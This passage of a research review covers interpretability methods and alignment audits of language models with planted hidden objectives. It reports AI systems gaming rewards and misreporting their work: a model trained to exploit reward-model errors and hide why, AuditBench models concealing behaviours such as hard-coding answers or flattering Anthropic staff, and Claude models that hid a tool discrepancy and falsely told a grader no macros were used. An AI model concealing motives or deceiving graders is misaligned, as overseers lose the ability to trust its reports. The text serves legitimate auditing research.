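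The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. First, every input produces a different activation at each layer, so the activation always identifies the input. Second, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough map can then identify the input 4 + 5 + 6 from its activation, add the first two numbers, and output 9 as the value of the network's variable, even if the network never added 4 and 5. After the exchange, the map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network answer 12.

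This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to match an algorithm for the task of John, Mary and the milk to Pythia models of several sizes. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. So a perfect score is weak evidence that a model uses the algorithm, unless the researcher also reports how flexible the map was.

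One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't compute much. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. But a linear map would miss a category that the model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

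Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names absent from the training data. They had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general procedure. For a harm category, one could similarly fit the map on requests about weapons and test it on requests about fraud.

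### Rival algorithms and equivalent ones

High interchange accuracy is stronger evidence for an algorithm if rival algorithms score badly on the same test. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this comparison for GPT-2 Small adding three numbers. At each layer, it tests seven candidates for what the model holds: each of the three numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total.

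The refusing model allows a similar comparison. An experimenter can use the bread request as the base and patch in the suspected harm category from another request. If that request is the bank letter, which is harmful but politely worded, the harm label predicts a refusal and the vocabulary label predicts an answer. If it is the fish question, the predictions are reversed. If patching in the category from the bank letter doesn't cause a refusal, and neither does patching in the letter's whole activation, the category may have its effect elsewhere in the model, and a learned direction that does cause a refusal at that point is suspect.

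When several descriptions pass, some may be the same explanation in different notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so descriptions that differ only in notation don't count as rivals.

Sun and Toneva also use it to test whether two models work in the same way, without first working out how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

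They tried this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six designs sorted the list, and the other two used counting to look for duplicates. Scores averaged 0.43 between sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the task of John, Mary and the milk, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in them.

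A researcher who has explained a small model could use this method to decide whether the explanation is likely to carry over to a larger one. Like other measures of similarity between models, it can't show that the original explanation was right.

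## Audits of models with planted traits and of released models

In an alignment audit, people investigate what a model tends to do and why, usually without knowing in advance what they will find. If they conclude that the model has no hidden aims, nobody can look up whether they are right, so audits are hard to score. Researchers therefore practise on planted-trait models, which they have trained to have a known hidden trait. On these models they can count how often each method leads to the right answer, and compare black-box with white-box methods.

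### Chocolate in an omelette

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models. They invented 52 errors, one of which was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette. Another, mentioned by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, was that reward models penalise advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues taught the model about the errors with invented documents, some of them about a fictional study from Oxford, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. At first its answers readily gave high scores as the reason for its behaviour, so they also trained it never to give this reason.

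Marks and colleagues call the resulting trait "reward-model sycophancy", which means doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. But the model might instead have learned 47 separate habits, which would produce the same behaviour in the 47 trained cases. To distinguish the two, the researchers tested five errors they had held back. The model had learned about these errors from the documents, but training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. A model that pursues high scores should exploit them anyway, whereas one with 47 separate habits should not. The model did exploit errors outside the trained set, including new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time.

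This is good evidence because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents describe them as earning high scores. If the five untrained behaviours had resembled the trained ones, for example if they had also involved adding odd ingredients to recipes, the model could have produced them simply by generalising from similar behaviours.

The test with the five errors does not rule out a third description, that the model may have learned to act like the AI systems in the documents. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the documents explicitly discussed AI systems that exploit reward models, so acting like those systems would also lead the model to exploit all 52 errors. A cleaner test would introduce a new error by describing only what reward models prefer, without mentioning any AI system that exploits it.

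### Four teams and one small set of documents

Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams of researchers who did not know how it had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

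Talking to the model revealed many oddities but not what connected them. When asked about chocolate in a recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of its reply, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to itself not to mention reward models. In later experiments, Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. When writing as the user, it sometimes asked pointed questions about the model's motives, apparently because it had learned to keep them secret only when writing as the assistant.

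Three teams reached the right explanation by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list of errors or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them. The team without the training data failed. Training data is neither black-box nor white-box evidence in the sense used so far, but it seems to have mattered more than either in this game.

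The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI system with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active until one turned out to respond to passages about errors in reward models. Marks and colleagues then entered the same sentence into a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning and uses nothing from inside the model. It found the incriminating documents equally well, because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly. The team's success therefore does not by itself show that the autoencoder can extract information missing from the model's answers.

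The autoencoder did better than the search tool when the auditor started from the behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returned other recipes. While the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active as well as features for cooking. Switching the reward-model error features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The auditor therefore had evidence of use as well as coverage for the label "reward-model error", which the search tool could not have provided.

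Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from which teams won, since the exercise had only four teams and one model. They also don't expect that a small set of documents will usually explain all of a real problem.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another passes off hard-coded answers as solutions to impossible programming problems.

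Four models were trained to show each behaviour, making 56 models in total. Two of the four learned it from sample conversations, and two from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had displayed it. One model in each pair was then trained mildly against admitting the behaviour, and the other more strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against admission, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

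The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Some of these tools gave the agent other ways to obtain text. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's message, and with text completion, the model continued raw text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" versions of these three tools, a helper model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Five other tools used the model's activations.

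The agent audited every model 16 times in every configuration, which comes to 11,648 audits. Each ended with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour. Overall success rates included:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
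| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded tools, all black-box, did best. But the 58.0% average for text completion hides a large difference between types of model. On models trained on documents, the rate was 86.6% after the milder training against admitting the behaviour and 82.6% after the stronger. Since the four types of model are equally common, the average for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will tend to reproduce them when asked to continue a text, so the tool suits the way Sheshadri and colleagues planted the trait in those models.

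White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents, with milder training against admissions, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. When either type had stronger training against admissions, the white-box tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest type, models trained on conversations and strongly trained against admissions. The average success rate across tools there was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

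In some cases, a white-box tool made a large difference that the averages conceal. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. On the easiest version, the agent identified it in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features for regulation and AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and the model's answers revealed the behaviour. However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits, so the agent could also find the behaviour without using activations.

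No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic employees. Scaffolded user sampling found the flattery in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users and people from other laboratories. The white-box tools had examined activations on 50 general prompts, and a category that matters only when a particular kind of user appears may not be active on any of them.

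Black-box evidence has not been enough in every audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Why a useful clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge model received a tool's output and a description of the true behaviour, and decided whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well in such tests did not always help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

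The gap exists partly because it is easier to judge a clue when you know the answer than to find the answer from the clue. Suppose an agent begins with 500 equally plausible behaviours, and a tool produces a clue that is 20 times as likely under the true behaviour as under any other. A judge who knows the true behaviour would call that strong evidence, but the clue raises the probability the agent should give that behaviour from 0.2% to only about 4%. The agent still has to think of the behaviour and test it.

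The agent often failed at this step. For the model that hard-coded answers, the sparse autoencoder returned a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code without testing for hard-coded answers. It also failed with black-box clues. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the reports from Petri described this accurately, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

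Agents also neglected good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolding helped partly because it made tool use depend less on the agent's initiative.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. The reports helped with some behaviours. Agents that had them identified the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 of 64 without them. But with a model that withheld information to protect animals, the reports reduced successful audits from 60 of 64 to 37. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those confessions.

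A tool's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to its value in an audit. Audit results are also a poor guide to a tool's accuracy, because the agent's failures may be due more to the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 than to the tools. A stronger investigator might have drawn the right conclusion from the programming feature. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

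### Finding the motive without the data

Training data had been decisive in the 2025 game, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether an agent could identify the same model's motive without that data. They gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 several tools, including a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences. They trained the autoencoder on general text with none of the invented documents about reward models.

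According to Anthropic, agents with this tool but no access to the training data uncovered the motive in 12–15% of audits. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to behave oddly, such as by adding chocolate to a recipe, and read descriptions of its activations during the response. In some of the descriptions, the behaviour was identified as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this behaviour with the others.

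This result has several limits. The autoencoder worked only on activations from just before the model's midpoint. At a layer two thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The researchers adjusted the scoring after noticing that the original rules gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. They calibrated the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then applied them to every audit. The change was therefore reasonable, but it favoured the kind of evidence under study.

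The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it may have supplied the idea of reward models from knowledge it inherited. Either way, auditors can use the description to find out what the model has learned, but they need a further test, such as the feature switching in the 2025 study, to find out what the model was using when it added the chocolate.

Repeating the audit would make a success more likely. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 audits would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report. But most of the reports would be wrong, and auditors would still have to work out which one to believe if nobody already knew the model's motive.

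An investigator's expectations mattered a lot when agents had access to the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked mainly there. Those restricted to the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

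### Are planted traits like natural ones?

The success rates matter for real audits only if planted traits resemble those that ordinary training produces. Planted traits may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, from which simple methods can recover the subject of the training data. A trait that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. Planted traits also fit a short description, because somebody had to write one before training the model. A natural category may be a mixture that no phrase describes well, in which case an auditor could not find it by the benchmark's definition.

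The method of planting also affects which tools look best. In both studies, some models learned the trait from documents that described it in plain words, and tools that recover text from a model or its data did well on them. Reinforcement learning can produce a trait without any document describing it. The AuditBench models trained on sample conversations are probably closer to this case, and they were harder to audit.

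Black-box and white-box tools might also compare differently on released models. Developers train released assistants extensively to sound helpful and honest, so their outputs might reveal less about their internal categories than a test model's do. That would make internal evidence relatively more useful than AuditBench suggests. But fine-tuning leaves traces in activations, which may have made white-box tools look better on the test models than they would on a released model. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because they don't know which of those models best approximates future ones.

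All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and the agent has to submit ten guesses. The success rates therefore measure how often it finds a trait that exists, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. That second rate matters a great deal for released models, because a developer who investigated ten suspicions after every audit would need to know how many to expect from a harmless model. The original Llama model also has quirks, so some of the agent's "wrong" guesses may have accurately described behaviour that nobody planted.

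### Replies in the wrong language

Audits of released models have no answer key, so investigators have to check their findings another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases from Anthropic's pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. In one such conversation, descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it wrote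 in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

The model seemed so fixed on the user's "real" language that the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is a strong check because the data exist independently of the verbalizer and the researchers had predicted what the examples would look like.

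The check supports their account of where the behaviour came from better than it supports the exact label. "The user is a native Russian speaker" and "the reply will be in Russian" would both be active early in these conversations, and the faulty examples could have taught the model either one. The difference matters little for repairing the training data, but an auditor could test for it with a user who says they grew up in Moscow and asks for a reply in French.

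### An answer of 491

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. It had ignored surprising tool results in this way in several cases during automated behavioural tests.

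The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only where the model wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which contained features for a number ending in 91 that were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on its earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This confirms the account of where 491 came from, using a method that does not depend on the verbalizer.

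It does much less to confirm the conclusion about deception. The graph traces numbers, and a model that intended to mislead the user could have computed 491 in the same way. The argument against a plan to deceive rests on the absence of earlier references to deception in the verbalizer's descriptions, which leave out a lot. The behaviour is also hard to classify. The user received the right answer to the sum but a false impression of what the tool had returned, so someone could reasonably call the reply correct, dishonest or both.

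### A false statement for the grader

The third case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway, and its script included a line saying that it had not. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but descriptions of its activations referred to one and presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader.

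Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning under controlled conditions in the experiment with odd and even numbers, where editing a description of the reward changed Opus 4.6's answers. Opus never mentioned the reward, but it always gave an odd number when its instructions contained no reward for even ones. So a model can respond to information about scoring without writing about it, and descriptions of its activations can reveal this.

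As a check on the Mythos case, this is weaker than the faulty data or the attribution graph, because it concerns a different model and a much simpler task. It makes the interpretation plausible but does not test it. A more direct test would be to tell the model that nobody would grade the script, or that the grader would see every macro, and observe whether the false line disappeared. A careful reader could have known from the false line in the output that something was wrong, and the descriptions added a possible reason for it.

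In all three cases, somebody first noticed strange behaviour or was already examining a suspicious transcript, and the white-box tool then produced a possible explanation. This is a narrower achievement than finding a hidden trait in a model that seems to behave well. Successful cases also can't show how often the descriptions led to wrong explanations. Anthropic itself seeks independent evidence before fully trusting the descriptions.

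### How far practitioners trust the tools

In 2025, Neel Nanda argued against his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A capable deceptive model could pass behavioural tests by saying whatever its testers wanted to hear. Nanda argued that people who therefore trust only the model's internals hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Tools for reading activations also make errors, and it is very hard to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism when researchers understand only part of it. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

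AuditBench allows a rough estimate of this asymmetry. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 22.2% of such traits, the average rate for the hardest models, then finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 8%. If it detects 86.6%, the best tool's rate on the easiest models, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1.5%. How much a clean audit should reassure us therefore depends heavily on which planted traits the real ones resemble, and nobody can yet establish that.

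Nanda recommended keeping interpretability and combining it with other imperfect methods whose errors differ. Suppose a behavioural test and an activation monitor each miss 30% of misaligned models. Together they miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same models. White-box evidence can therefore be useful even when it is less accurate than the best black-box method, provided it fails on different cases. Henry also notes Nanda's view that interpretability would justify the investment even if it helped only with systems short of superintelligence.

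A similar view seems to have influenced research at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and others on its interpretability team describe shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems and testing empirically whether their methods help.

Developers now use audits as part of a larger argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, the results of training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Among other limitations, the report notes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment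 confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than expected.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

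The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not audit the models itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their reasoning also implies that if limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if audits find no more problems than before.

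On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting less effective, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that affected real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

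According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor models in use, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute wrote of monitoring in general that many of the techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".
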